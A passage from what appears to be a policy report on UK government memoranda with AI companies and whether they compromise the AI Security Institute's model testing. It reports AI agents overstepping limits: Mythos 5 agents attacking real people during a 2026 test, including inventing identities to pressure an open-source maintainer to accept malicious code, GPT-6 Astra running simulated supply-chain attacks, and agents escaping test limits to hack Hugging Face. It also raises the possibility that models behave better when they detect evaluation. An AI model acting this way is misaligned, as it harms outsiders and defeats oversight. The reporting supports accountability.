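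Buyers usually try to offset the early participants' advantage by giving all bidders the same information, with enough time to use it. This works well for documents but less well for what engineers learn from months of conversation, which may never have been written down. The Act also forbids only an *unfair* advantage and leaves the buyer to judge what is unfair. Simply understanding the customer better may not count as unfair.

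### What the GOV.UK record shows

The department published a notice of market engagement for the GOV.UK assistant. Six days later it held a 30-minute webinar with time for questions, limited each company to two people, and promised to make a recording available. The tender came more than four months after the webinar, so a company that missed it had time to catch up. All of this helped the department's case that the competition was fair.

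Officials' contact with AI vendors began before the webinar. In the March notice, they wrote that the scan phase had consisted of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors", which had taught them about current agents and future developments. They did not name the vendors, but Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it had just signed a memorandum on much the same subject. Clifford had publicly recommended such partnerships, so they were not secretive.

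Anthropic later described the assistant as "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with the department since signing the memorandum. If that is accurate, the memorandum affected the procurement, at least by giving the company a better idea of what officials wanted. In that case, the government's claim that the memorandum left later decisions open is true only in the sense that officials could still choose another company.

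In the March notice, officials also sought companies that were developing agents with their own language models, and told consultancies and integrators that the exercise was not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. This restriction is defensible if the aim is to learn what the best models can do, but it leaves few likely bidders. By the tender deadline, OpenAI and Cohere had memoranda too, so Anthropic probably had a smaller advantage over them than over a company without one. The August notice did not repeat the restriction, though the conditions of participation were on a separate portal.

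Because the department valued the contract at £0, it probably had no statutory duty to remove an early advantage or to prepare a conflicts assessment, though it may have done both anyway. The duties in sections 16 and 17, like the Act's rules on conflicts of interest, apply to contracts above the threshold. In March the department had expected to use the "competitive flexible procedure", which is for contracts above the threshold, but by August it was treating the purchase as below it. The notices do not show how many companies bid, how they scored or what the vendors in the scan phase had learned, so it is unclear whether Anthropic won because it knew the department or because it made the best bid.

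The next competition will be more valuable. The department intended the pilots to lead to "national-level procurements", which would almost certainly be large enough for the full duties to apply. Anthropic's engineers have been working alongside civil servants at GDS and will know the system better than any rival. The company says it wants the government to be able to maintain the assistant itself, which would make it easier to change supplier. Anthropic will still have a large advantage in that competition, gained within the rules, unless the government also gives other bidders the pilot's results and technical design in good time.

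## What happened to model access and the institute's findings

The institute published its most damaging findings about Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026, more than a year after both companies signed memoranda. It also lost early access to some American models for several weeks during that period, apparently because the White House had asked the companies to withhold them.

### Published assessments

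The institute (AISI) lists its work on a public blog. After its two pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024, it next posted an assessment of named models on 26 November 2025. That post covered the alignment of three Claude models, meaning how reliably they act as intended. Anthropic had given the institute a snapshot of one of them, Opus 4.5, before its release.

The department agreed three of the four memoranda during those eleven months, so a critic could reasonably ask whether the institute had become more discreet while ministers were courting the companies. It had not stopped testing, because in December 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that drew on two years of evaluations. In 2026 it named models much more often. These are the main assessments from that year:

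| Published | Model | Access and set-up | Main finding | Unwelcome to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | A model not on general release | First to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Probably not |
| Late April or early May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The institute's usual cyber tasks | Second to complete one of the simulated attacks | Probably not |
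| 4 August | Mythos 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Misuse filters off, internet on | 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | Yes |
| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Before release, misuse filters off | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | Yes |
| 23 October | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Simulated copies of the July test | Often gave invalid reasons for attacking people | Yes |
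| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber safeguards off | Both broke into the institute's hardest simulated network | Partly |

In late November 2026, no title on the blog named a model from Google DeepMind or Cohere. Cohere was probably absent only because the institute gave priority to more powerful models. Google DeepMind's absence is more surprising, because its memorandum contains the strongest promise to the institute. Their testing partnership dates from 2023, so the testing presumably happened and the results went elsewhere. The strength of a company's written promise did not determine how much the public learned about its models.

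Outsiders must partly guess whether a company dislikes a finding. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack, which would take a human about 20 hours, in three of ten attempts. That is alarming for anyone who runs a network, but Anthropic was already limiting the model to selected users, and evidence of its power may have helped sell it to security teams. The institute also said that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would beat a well-protected one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had outpaced even that.

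The December report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026), is similar. Its findings are uncomfortable for OpenAI but agree with the company's earlier rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber-security. The team stressed that the results do not apply to the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the report by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

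The September finding on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of independence because it was in tension with OpenAI's own account. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

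Before Astra's release, the institute had tested whether it would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cyber-security exercise. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real person or system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Constantin (2026) gives the rate in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

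Both accounts can be right, since a model might behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a hacking exercise. OpenAI itself added a note on 9 September saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The institute gave its paper a title that OpenAI must have disliked, but published it 25 days after the launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model in its first three weeks.

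### The July incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Researchers had been giving seven models a hacking exercise in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. They had allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

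Some of the agents targeted real people. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 wrote malicious code for an open-source project, then invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

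The institute's summary reported that this had happened in 10 of 122 runs, an average of 8% across all seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The other case was in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, or about 3%.

The institute published its report within a week and acknowledged its mistakes. In some runs it had misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed no legitimate solution existed. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live, and it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It planned an outside review by METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models.

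But the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret. It had to tell GitHub, which hosts the project, and the people its agents had contacted, and any of them could have made it public. The August report is therefore weaker evidence of the institute's independence than the September one. If the institute had withheld the September result, perhaps nobody outside the institute and OpenAI would have known.

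### Who decides what to publish

The memoranda do not settle who controls publication, and the institute's posts give no general rule. Publication practice varied with the type of work.

The institute published its assessments of dangerous capabilities under its own name, but the public relied more on the companies for information about the work on safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the Anthropic and OpenAI websites for details of the collaborations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) draws on Anthropic's account. According to that account, government researchers received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees, and internal security information. They tried to get round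 early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

Leaving the details to the companies is defensible because publishing a way round a safeguard before the company has fixed it would help attackers. It also lets a company decide how much to reveal about weaknesses that government researchers found in its product.

The institute and Anthropic followed up the July incident by each publishing an investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, evidently having agreed on the date. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation for the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

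XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may more often detect that they are being evaluated, in which case they might behave worse in real use. Anthropic would obviously prefer the first explanation, so willingness to disagree in public counts in the institute's favour.

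It is unclear what would have happened if Anthropic had objected to publication altogether. The institute can switch off a company's filters only as what it calls "a trusted testing partner", so the company can get its objections heard even without a formal veto.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

Anthropic offers its strongest models in two forms. Fable is available to the general public and blocks some requests about hacking and biology, while Mythos blocks fewer requests and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) confirms the June date. News reports sometimes confuse the releases, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* puts the launch of Mythos 5 in April.

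Later in June, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Even so, the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, when the incident occurred. It was better placed than the EU's cyber-security agency, which began testing the model only in September, after months of talks.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times reported this about a week later, and said that comparable American organisations had received access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no company had kept a major model from the institute before. ITPro claims only that the institute had never missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, which is safer because other developers may have launched large models that the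 institute never saw.

The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. Its spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with the company, and had tested another company's model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the week before. Both companies had memoranda and launched their models within three days of each other, but the institute had not seen Anthropic's model before its launch.

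Anthropic gave no reason, but the evidence points mainly to the US government. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The timing also fits other explanations. The institute's incident report had come out four weeks earlier, so the company might have been annoyed or worried about the institute's security. Ticong notes that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident. However, Anthropic also continued to investigate the July incident, and its report came out alongside the institute's, which would be odd for a company that had taken offence.

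On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. An American official said that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra would be consistent with that policy if American testers had gone first.

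Accounts differ on which models the request covered. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) writes that it covered the models released on 22 September, and counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Kelly may be right, but Stan identifies only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. Kelly's headline is also tentative ("could withhold"), and neither company confirmed that it had refused the institute access to Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna.

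The accounts also differ on how forceful Washington was. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Stan and Kelly describe a request. "Request" is more accurate, since none of them mentions a legal order. Still, Anthropic had good reason to take a request seriously, because export controls had cut off its foreign users three months earlier.

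The institute's response was restrained. Its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. It kept publishing, including a critical post on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story. On 1 October it described how it had tightened the security of its tests. That may have helped its case in Washington, although the Americans' stated concern was with their own systems, not the institute's.

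Outside observers were more alarmed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, thought the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was only the start, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the loss a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. If Brundage is right, an American review can't fully replace a British one, even for people who care only about safety and not Britain's influence.

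On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary saying that American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, and includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. But the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google probably never stopped giving the institute access.

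Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the government got access back after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap is 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, and the White House may have made its request well before Politico heard of it. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require it. OpenAI evidently shared GPT-6.2 Astra, because by 1 December the institute had tested it with its cyber safeguards off. It is less clear whether Anthropic ever handed over Mythos 5.1.

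### How much the memoranda helped

The memoranda did not secure the institute's access to models. Anthropic had signed one and was already working with GOV.UK, but it released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This broke no promise, because none of the four memoranda covers testing before release.

Access did not track the companies' commercial progress either. OpenAI had paused its British data-centre project in April but still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic withheld a model, even though its work in public services was going better. If good commercial relations led to early access, the two companies should have done the opposite, though two decisions in one week are weak evidence.

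In this dispute, a foreign government that wanted to see the models first put pressure on two companies at once. It would presumably have pressed them just as hard if they had signed research agreements that didn't mention public services. Nobody has reported a company threatening to use access as leverage, which is what critics of the memoranda mostly fear.

This is also awkward for defenders of bundling. A company can trade access for a minister's goodwill only if it controls that access, and in September 2026 Washington could apparently overrule it. Google DeepMind's memorandum includes a promise to support the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal, but that deal did not prevent the White House's request. The memoranda may have made Anthropic and OpenAI more willing to resume sharing once Washington allowed it. However, Butcher credits Narayan's lobbying and does not mention the memoranda.

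### Findings nobody can see

The published assessments are reassuring evidence that the institute was willing to embarrass companies that ministers were promoting, but much weaker evidence that it always did so.

Some findings never become public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. Its blog has only a handful of posts on named models, so it presumably reported most of these vulnerabilities to the companies in private. Doing so is usually responsible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the institute is keeping a weakness quiet to protect users or to protect a partnership.

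Softened wording is just as hard to detect. The institute asked readers to interpret the July incident "with caution and nuance" and stressed several times that its set-up did not reflect normal use. Those caveats were fair, but a lenient assessor would have written them too. The same is true of its choice to lead with 10 runs in 122, which makes Mythos 5 look less aggressive than nine in 43 does, though readers can work out the higher rate from the report. Only earlier drafts could show whether anyone had asked for gentler language.

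Some tests were never started. The clearest known example is bias, which ministers openly dropped from the institute's work in February 2025, and nothing suggests that Anthropic asked them to. If a manager quietly chose not to examine a model that a department was about to adopt, a list of publications would not show it. Google DeepMind's absence from the titles could reflect a decision like that, a preference for publishing elsewhere, or chance.

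Finally, there is no good comparison group for judging whether the memoranda changed how the institute treats companies. A good one would consist of similar developers without memoranda whose models the institute tested in the same way. The blog has no assessment named after a model from Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. It does cover some Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which the institute tested jointly with its American counterpart and found less capable of cyber-attacks than the leading American models. But anyone can download open-weight models like these, so the institute could publish any findings about them without risking its access.

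Comparing the same companies before and after they signed does not help much to isolate the memoranda's effect either, because the institute's name, remit and parent department all changed between late 2024 and late 2026, and the models became far more dangerous. The institute might have published in much the same pattern without any memoranda.

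## Does the argument that the roles conflict succeed?

A conflict of interest can exist even if every finding is honest, so the institute's public criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI does not settle whether it had one. The argument that promoting companies conflicts with assessing their models has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The institute's findings can harm an AI company.
2. The department gains from that company's investment and products.
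3. The department can influence the institute.
4. Covering both subjects in one agreement raises the cost of upsetting the company.
5. So the institute's judgement of the company's models is at risk.

Judgement here includes choosing what to test and when to publish, as well as reaching the finding itself.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how DSIT was set up, and they would have been true even if it had never signed a memorandum. Together they are enough to establish an organisational conflict of interest. Premise 4, the only one about the memoranda, is by far the weakest. The argument therefore succeeds in showing that the department had a conflict in 2025, but not that the memoranda made it much worse.

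### What the critics objected to

Critics of the memoranda rarely argued that the roles conflict. Most of their public criticism was about data, secrecy or dependence on American suppliers.

The BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services* reported that the agreement could give OpenAI access to government data. It quoted Martha Dark of Foxglove, a digital rights group, who said the data would be of "enormous commercial value" for training ChatGPT. Chi Onwurah also wanted to know what would happen to the data, and she worried about public trust. Computing quoted her as saying the public was "certainly not convinced that the tech giants are on their side". She cited the Horizon scandal, in which faulty Post Office software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. The department replied that OpenAI would get no government datasets and that any purchase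 would follow the usual process.

On secrecy, Foxglove called the agreement "hopelessly vague", and the BBC noted that Kyle had dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025, a few months before the signing. In *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Kirkwood (2025) feared that Kyle's closeness to American firms gave them an advantage in getting partnerships. She pointed to a separate deal with Google Cloud. A government source had told the Guardian that the deal did not go to tender because "no money was changing hands". This is a complaint about favouritism between suppliers, which a rival company could make even if the institute did not exist.

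Kirkwood focused on dependence, arguing that regulators may no longer be able to enforce the rules against a supplier once its technology is part of critical public infrastructure. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* links dependence to low prices. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to the American government for as little as $1, which smaller rivals could not match. An agency that builds its systems around a cheap product finds it hard to switch later. The GOV.UK assistant carries the same risk, because its contract has an estimated value of £0.

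In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked about the effect of concentrating partnerships on a few large American companies. According to Hansard, Narayan replied that working with international companies was "critical" to bringing capabilities, expertise and infrastructure to the UK. He had been franker a month earlier, when a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether Britain had historically not been good enough at buying from its own companies. He said "Without a doubt", according to the uncorrected transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

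Dark's best-known line is that Kyle seemed determined to put "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse". She was presumably talking about dependence too, because her sentence ends "when it comes to UK sovereignty". Without that ending, the line sounds like an accusation that companies were overseeing themselves.

### Who says the assessments are compromised

A narrower charge would be that the institute tests a company less rigorously, or says less about what it finds, because ministers want the company's investment or products. Nobody appears to have made that charge outright in the press coverage of the memoranda or in the parliamentary exchanges about them, though a few people came close.

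City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reported that unnamed civil-liberties and digital-rights groups saw "a potential bypass of independent oversight structures like the AI Safety Institute". They seem to have feared that OpenAI's products would reach public services without the institute examining them. Their concern is almost the opposite of the narrower charge, because they regarded the institute as independent and wanted more scrutiny from it.

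Engadget suggested a mechanism much like the one in the argument, in which OpenAI could make regulators dependent on its tools and so "more inclined to favor the company in policy decisions". But Engadget was guessing at OpenAI's commercial strategy, and the institute is not a regulator. Privacy International wrote of "regulatory capture" and of a British government that increasingly deals with AI companies as a customer and business partner, but it was mainly concerned with personal data and transparency.

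Kirkwood did criticise what the institute studies. She thought the information OpenAI supplied about its models' risks would keep officials focused on "bogus debates about existential risk" instead of climate damage and harm from automated decisions. If she is right, a company is influencing the government's research agenda. But the institute had listed weapons and loss of control among its priorities in its 2023 founding paper, long before the memoranda, and Kirkwood would presumably dislike that focus even if no company had encouraged it.

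In her September 2026 letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah applied the words "clear conflict of interest" to Matt Clifford's two jobs, not to the government's roles. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She did not connect the two subjects. In October, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House, a magazine about Parliament, that the institute was "treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder". The headline was about whether the institute was still fit for purpose, not whether commercial ties had influenced its findings.

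In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, among them the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. The list does not include a conflict between promotion and assessment.

Perhaps no one has made this charge because campaigners who distrust technology companies take little interest in the institute's work, while people who value that work worry more that the institute will lose access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, advised the institute against leading the deployment of AI in the public sector, but their reason was that this would overstretch its technical staff. The absence of an accuser does not show that there was no conflict, but it does mean that ministers have not had to answer the charge directly.

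They have offered a general view that safety and adoption help each other. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people too often think of the two as "involving trade-offs", and that he was more interested in the "very significant overlaps". Three weeks later, according to Hansard, he answered a question about the memoranda by listing both Anthropic's work on GOV.UK and the institute's research with the companies. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a government must choose between safety and growth, but it does not settle whether officials who want a product to succeed should have authority over the people testing it.

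### Findings that harm a company

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that the institute licenses nothing. In an April 2026 answer published by Hansard, Narayan said its role is to build an evidence base about risks to inform government decisions. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, put it to him that Britain does not require AI to be approved before release, as it does medicines. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute assesses models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. A company could therefore release a model even if the institute's report on it was very unfavourable.

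A finding without legal force can still harm a company, because customers, investors and ministers read it. On 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself. About ten weeks later, MPs recommended new laws. Findings about today's models can be used to argue for restricting the next ones. The institute cannot stop a launch, so publishing is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a reluctant company. A decision to delay or soften a report therefore matters more than it would for a body with other powers.

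A better objection is that many findings help the company. The AI Security Institute says its work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments and to "help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems". A developer that learns of a weakness before launch gets expert help it might otherwise have had to pay for. This is probably a large part of why companies cooperate though no law requires them to.

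But it applies to weaknesses that a company can quietly fix. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for weeks when the institute reported that it attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Premise 1 is true of findings like that one, and the argument doesn't depend on it being true of others.

### The department's stake

Ministers' statements support premise 2. They wanted the jobs and data centres at a bad time for the economy. The BBC reported forecasts that it had grown by only 0.1% to 0.2% in the quarter before the OpenAI signing. Narayan told the human rights committee that Britain needed enough capital investment to be "at least on the table" in AI. When he listed the government's memoranda in March 2026, he pointed out that all the partners had a significant presence in Britain and that many were expanding.

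These are public benefits, and nobody in the department was going to pocket them, but they still count as a secondary interest.

A stronger objection to premise 2 is that the gains have been small so far. OpenAI has paused its main British project, and the Anthropic contract was apparently worth nothing. This does not show that premise 2 was false when Kyle signed, because the hope of a gain can influence officials before they know whether it will arrive. But it suggests that the government had less to lose by annoying OpenAI in December 2026 than in July 2025.

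Having several partners also reduces the government's stake in each. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he wanted a choice of suppliers "so that you can bargain effectively". The team behind GOV.UK Chat had moved from OpenAI's models to Claude without much trouble, so a damaging finding about one company need not ruin a public service. But ministers cannot avoid a finding by switching supplier if it applies to all of them. Onwurah, who attended the same hearing, said that in the institute's December 2025 report testers had got round the safeguards of every system they tried.

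The best objection to premise 2 is that a government that uses a product also has more reason to want it tested rigorously. If an assistant gives job seekers bad advice, the minister who launched it will get the blame. Departments also have a legal motive. When Chakrabarti asked whether departments that deploy AI are accountable for discriminatory outputs, Narayan confirmed that they are.

The objection is strong until the government buys the product. After a public launch, a minister still wants to know about a fault but has an obvious reason to prefer learning about it privately. A customer also needs to know only about the product it uses. The Ministry of Justice needs to know whether ChatGPT summarises a document correctly, but it has no comparable need to know whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, which is the sort of question the institute exists to answer.

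Ministers' decision to remove bias from the institute's remit fits the objection even less well. They announced it in February 2025, in the same press release as the Anthropic memorandum. A department can be legally liable for discriminatory outputs, so a prudent customer would want independent experts to look for them.

### The department's influence over the institute

Kyle told Parliament on 24 February 2025, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A secretary of state who could rename the institute and end its work on bias could influence it.

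Ministers also controlled the institute's legal status. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a promise to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, but the promise then faded. Clark gave her answer about statutory powers on 18 July 2025, three days before the department signed with OpenAI, and began it by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". The timing was probably a coincidence, but it illustrates the problem, because the department deciding whether to strengthen the institute was also finishing a deal with a company that the institute tested.

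On 10 December 2025, an MP called for "independent oversight" and a stronger statutory remit for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The government published the Google DeepMind memorandum the next day. In February 2026, Narayan told the human rights committee that he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design, though he would keep the question under review. He judged the design by whether a change would improve the institute's capabilities and its access to models, and did not mention independence.

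Defenders can reply that choosing the subjects of research is different from dictating the results. Governments decide how much to spend on cancer research without telling anyone what a trial should find. Responsibility for the institute and for the public-service pilots was also split between ministers to some extent. Narayan, who answered for the institute, told the committee that he was "definitely not responsible" for deploying AI in public services, which was Ian Murray's job.

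That separation was limited, however. Narayan was then Minister for AI Opportunities, and he told the same committee that one of his first acts as minister had been to approach companies in every part of the AI industry. He and Murray both worked under Liz Kendall, who had signed the Google DeepMind memorandum. According to Hansard, in March 2026 Narayan described the institute as working with national security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". A researcher there who read that could reasonably wonder whether a finding that slowed adoption would count as good work.

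No public evidence shows that a minister ever asked for a different result, but Premise 3 requires only the ability to influence the institute. The evidence for that ability is strong for the institute's research topics and legal status, and much weaker for its conclusions.

### What a single agreement adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the institute has an adverse finding about a company's model. If it publishes, there is a 10% chance that the company will cut off access worth 10, so the expected loss is 1. Now suppose that commercial cooperation worth 40 is also at stake, and that an angry company would withdraw both. The expected loss rises to 10% of 50, which is 5. If publication is worth 3 to the public, it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

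But the company also has more to lose by retaliating, because it would give up public-sector customers and ministers' goodwill. If that lowers the chance of retaliation to 2%, the expected loss is 1 again.

| Invented case | Chance of retaliation | Value at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Access and commerce, company as touchy as before | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Access and commerce, company more cautious | 2% | 50 | 1 |

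If five times as much is at stake, the expected loss rises unless the chance of retaliation falls to a fifth or less of what it was. Nobody knows the real figures, so premise 4 could be true of some companies but not others.

The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the cautious case, access accounts for 0.2 of the expected loss and commerce for 0.8. Researchers who care only about access now stand to lose 0.2 rather than 1, while the department's commercial officials, who previously had nothing at risk, stand to lose 0.8. Bundling could therefore make the researchers bolder and the department more nervous, and its effect on what the public learns would depend on which of them decides what to publish.

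An angry company is also unlikely to withdraw everything, because it would lose the money it makes from public bodies. It would do better to keep those customers and withhold its next model, and none of the memoranda prevents this. In that case the government's expected loss is 1, the same as without a commercial deal, and bundling neither weakens nor protects the institute. Bundling would protect the institute only if the company believed that ministers would take their business elsewhere.

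A company's threat to cancel a data centre is more believable than a threat to refuse sales, because the company is spending its own money and can spend it in another country. Premise 4 therefore fits OpenAI best, since its memorandum is the only one that mentions AI Growth Zones. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it named regulation and energy costs among the conditions that had to improve. But nobody has reported that the institute had anything to do with the pause, and the institute's most damaging findings about OpenAI's models came months later.

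The memoranda are not legally binding, as defenders often point out, but this only partly helps their case. It makes the commercial promises less valuable, but it also makes the research promises easier to withdraw. Under its memorandum with the UK government, OpenAI can stop cooperating without legal penalty. If a contract obliged it to supply its models for testing, the institute could publish a harsh report and still insist on seeing the next model.

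The most damaging objection to premise 4 is that the department had both aims before it signed anything. In January 2025 it already wanted Anthropic's help with public services and access to Anthropic's models, and a hostile report that month would have put both at risk. Signing still made a difference, because it turned a hope into a public promise with a minister's name attached, and ministers don't want such promises to fail.

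But a memorandum about public services alone would have created the same embarrassment. The institute's American counterpart had already shown that the research could have its own document. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 on research, testing and evaluation. If DSIT had copied those and put its commercial plans in a separate document, the same secretary of state would still have wanted both relationships to go well. The pressure came from having one department in charge of both, and using one document probably added little to it.

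### Where judgement is most exposed

The conclusion that judgement was at risk holds without premise 4, but the risk varied by type of decision. Suppressing a finished result would be difficult because many of the institute's technical staff could earn more in the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Someone who objected to a cover-up could therefore afford to resign and might well disclose it. The same job market gives a researcher who hopes to work for one of the companies a reason to favour it, but that conflict is personal, and colleagues can check the researcher's work.

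Those protections do little if a manager quietly decides not to run a test that could produce awkward results, because nobody would have to lie and there would be no draft to leak.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice such a choice. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Hansard, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". There are decent reasons for this, since a company may not want its rivals to know that a launch is near, but they mostly disappear once the model is on sale.

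A select committee could ask the same questions in private, but one has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, complained that his committee had asked to meet in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. He objected to the discourtesy and delay but did not allege bias, and the institute had spent part of that time dealing with its own security incident. But as long as the government withholds the list of tests, MPs cannot tell whether a company refused access or the institute decided not to examine it.

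## Ways to keep promotion and assessment apart

The useful remedies address three of the four premises: the department's stake in the companies, its influence over the institute, and the effect of covering everything in one agreement. They leave premise 1, that the institute's findings can harm a company, because there would be little point in an institute whose findings were harmless. The remedies range from publishing more documents to passing an Act of Parliament.

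### Publishing the terms and contacts

The four memoranda are public. The government could also publish the terms on which the institute tests models, and a log of the companies' meetings with officials who run pilots, seek investment or carry out tests. Ministers already publish lists of their outside meetings, but these give each meeting's subject in only a few words and don't cover most officials.

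The institute could also publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date it got access to each and any refusals of access. It could wait until a model was on sale before listing it, so that rivals would not learn about the launch in advance.

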